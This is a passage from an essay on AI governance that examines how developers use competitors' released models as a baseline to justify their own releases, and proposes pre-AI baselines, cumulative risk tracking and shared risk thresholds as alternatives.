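Lawyers call this a "but-for" test, because it checks whether the harm would have happened but for one party's conduct. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, though they do not offer a full legal analysis.

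A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gave a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. Each developer can therefore say that its own project adds less than three percentage points, and the three contributions counted this way total less than nine of the 89 points.

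Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, make the most detailed case that companies can use each other's models to excuse their own risks. They found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some way. They include Meta because of its "uniquely enable" test, though they say it is unclear how Meta applies it. They warn of a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. The Center for AI Policy had raised the question of rival models when Meta published its framework. Before that, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to do so.

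OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models before releasing it, and the release shows how such a sequence could start. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* called the baseline of existing models a "moving target". It reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Either company could have cited gpt-oss in its defence, although there is no evidence that either did.

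OpenAI also wrote a version of this reasoning into its rules for closed models. A clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025), but it is stricter than Meta's "uniquely enable" test, which did not require Meta to be safer than the rival it cited. Requiring stronger safeguards than the other developer's would also stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but both could still lower them almost to nothing if a third company had none.

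Mutual excuse comes closest to a true circle when companies act on predictions. A publishes because it expects B to publish, and B publishes because it expects the same of A. Both predictions come true, but only because both companies acted on them. Suppose publishing is worth 3 units to a company, and the harm to society is 10 units whether one company publishes or both do. If A cares about all of that harm, its results are as follows:

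| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0 | −10 |
| A publishes | −7 | −7 |

A and B each do better by publishing if they expect the other to publish, and by withholding if they expect the other to withhold. Both would prefer that neither published, but they may both publish because neither trusts the other to hold back. This is a coordination failure, and a credible agreement could solve it. But if A cares about only a tenth of the harm, it weighs 3 units of benefit against at most 1 unit of harm, so it publishes whatever B does. A's argument about substitutes is then only an excuse, and an agreement would need penalties to work.

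### What defenders of the comparison can reply

A defender can say that the comparison is true when the developer makes it. If attackers already succeed 1.9% of the time with published models, withholding a model that would raise the rate to 2.0% prevents an increase of only 0.1 percentage points. Similarly, the NTIA left out the risks of weights already in circulation because a restriction works best on models that are still unpublished.

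The idea of marginal risk also has support outside the companies that benefit from it. Williams and colleagues call it a sensible approach in general, and cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report among the works that brought it into use. Tse and colleagues report that the 2026 edition also weighs benefits against added risk. However, even if the benefits of one release outweigh its added risk, that does not limit how much risk a series of releases can add.

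This reply works well for a single decision about a model that attackers can easily replace with another. It is weaker for a developer that expects to make the same decision ten times. That developer controls the whole series, so it should also compare the world after all ten releases with the world after none.

The comparison also has to be accurate. According to Williams and colleagues, even when a rival's model is equally capable, a company can lower its safeguards without increasing misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, an attacker might pick a famous model over a more dangerous one that few people have heard of. This matters for Llama, which was among the best-known open models.

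Accidents are different because one accident does not replace another. *marginal risk is bs* raises the question of whether a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic becomes acceptable once a second, equally careless laboratory exists. It does not, but the marginal-risk calculation gives the same answer. The monthly chance that at least one laboratory starts a pandemic is 1.99%, so the second still adds 0.99 percentage points. Similarly, if a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, another such model can harm additional people. Each model's existence can excuse the other's release only if the models are substitutes.

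Another reply is that one company's restraint changes little if substitutes exist. The evidence on open models supports this for releases below the frontier, provided the substitutes are as useful to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum adds that holding a company to a fixed historical standard could handicap it if its competitors are less careful. A cautious developer might then lose customers and influence without making anyone safer.

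That is a strong argument against expecting Meta to solve the problem alone. But it understates the effect of restraint, because publishing a model also changes the baseline for everyone else. If Meta withholds a frontier model, its rivals can't use that model to justify their own releases. This matters less if they would have published anyway, which may often be true of Chinese developers trying to catch up.

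The hardest reply to answer is that measuring from a fixed baseline attributes the effects of many releases to one. Suppose ten different companies had made the ten releases in the first example. Measured from the start, the tenth company's model appears to add a full point, although it added only 0.1. A new model that gave attackers no more help than the tenth already gives would also exceed the 0.2-point limit, even though withholding it would achieve nothing.

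A fair way to divide the blame is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each model adds over every order in which the companies could have published. In the example of A and B, whichever comes first adds 1.0 point and the other adds nothing, so each is responsible for 0.5. This avoids blaming one company for the whole increase or excusing them all, but it does not determine how much of an increase society should accept.

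### A baseline without AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers state their choice clearly.

A pre-AI baseline excludes both a developer's earlier models and its rivals' models, so neither can hide an increase in risk. In the ten-release example, the third model fails. In the example of A and B, both models fail because each raises the success rate by a point over what attackers could do without AI. Meta moved partly toward this baseline in April 2026.

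However, this baseline gets harder to measure every year. For the 2025 uplift trials, researchers already had to remove AI summaries from search results, and volunteers who work without AI will become harder to find. Defences also change. If software companies use AI to repair flaws, attackers with 2023 tools would do worse today than they did in 2023, so analysts have to decide whether to hold defenders' tools fixed as well as attackers'. A pre-AI comparison also does not show whether withholding one more model would help, so a developer still needs the ordinary marginal comparison for that.

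### Counting the total

A developer can measure both what a release adds to the tools now available and what all releases have added since a fixed date. Meta could do this for its own models without anyone's cooperation, by comparing each one with the tools that attackers had before the first LLaMA. This would solve the problem of a developer's earlier models becoming part of the baseline for its later ones.

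Having each company track its own total would not solve the problem of many developers. If ten companies publish one model each, each company's total shows only 0.1 points. *marginal risk is bs* raises the same objection to letting each developer increase risk at a fixed rate, because if ten companies each add 1% a month, the total grows by 10% a month. Someone would have to keep a total for the whole industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes making risk measures sensitive to this kind of accumulation as an unsolved problem.

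Companies would also have to decide in advance what to do when the combined risk gets too high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends being ready to reduce it by then. Developers of closed models could tighten their filters or withdraw a model. Nobody can withdraw open weights, so their developers could only stop publishing new ones and help strengthen society's defences. This is a good reason to set a lower limit for open releases than for closed ones.

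### Shared limits

Safety-critical industries have fixed risk limits that don't depend on what competitors do. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

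European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones. Under the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. This baseline also moves, but it can't rise, because the rule allows no increase in risk. Every model in the ten-release example would have failed this test. The danger in marginal-risk rules comes from combining a moving baseline with permission to add a little risk each time.

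Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel sees an urgent need for shared risk thresholds, and that nobody has yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They want developers to set more cautious triggers for open models than for closed ones. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues suggest that the limit for a model whose weights will be published might be halfway to a human expert's ability. That would leave a margin for testing mistakes and for later improvements by users.

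Such a capability limit would apply to both A and B, regardless of what the other did. It is also easier to check than a probability of catastrophe. Researchers can't estimate that probability for AI the way engineers do for aircraft, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence. But the limit is only a proxy for risk and still needs enforcement. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice seemed to let companies compare their security measures with those of open models, but left it unclear whether they could do the same for safety.

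A shared limit on total risk could create a new race. If the limit left room for only two more small increases, every company would have a reason to release its model before others used up that room. Regulators could prevent this by dividing the allowance in advance or by limiting what each model can do. But a developer in a country that rejected the limit could still release a more dangerous model, and companies elsewhere could again cite a rival's model to justify releasing their own.
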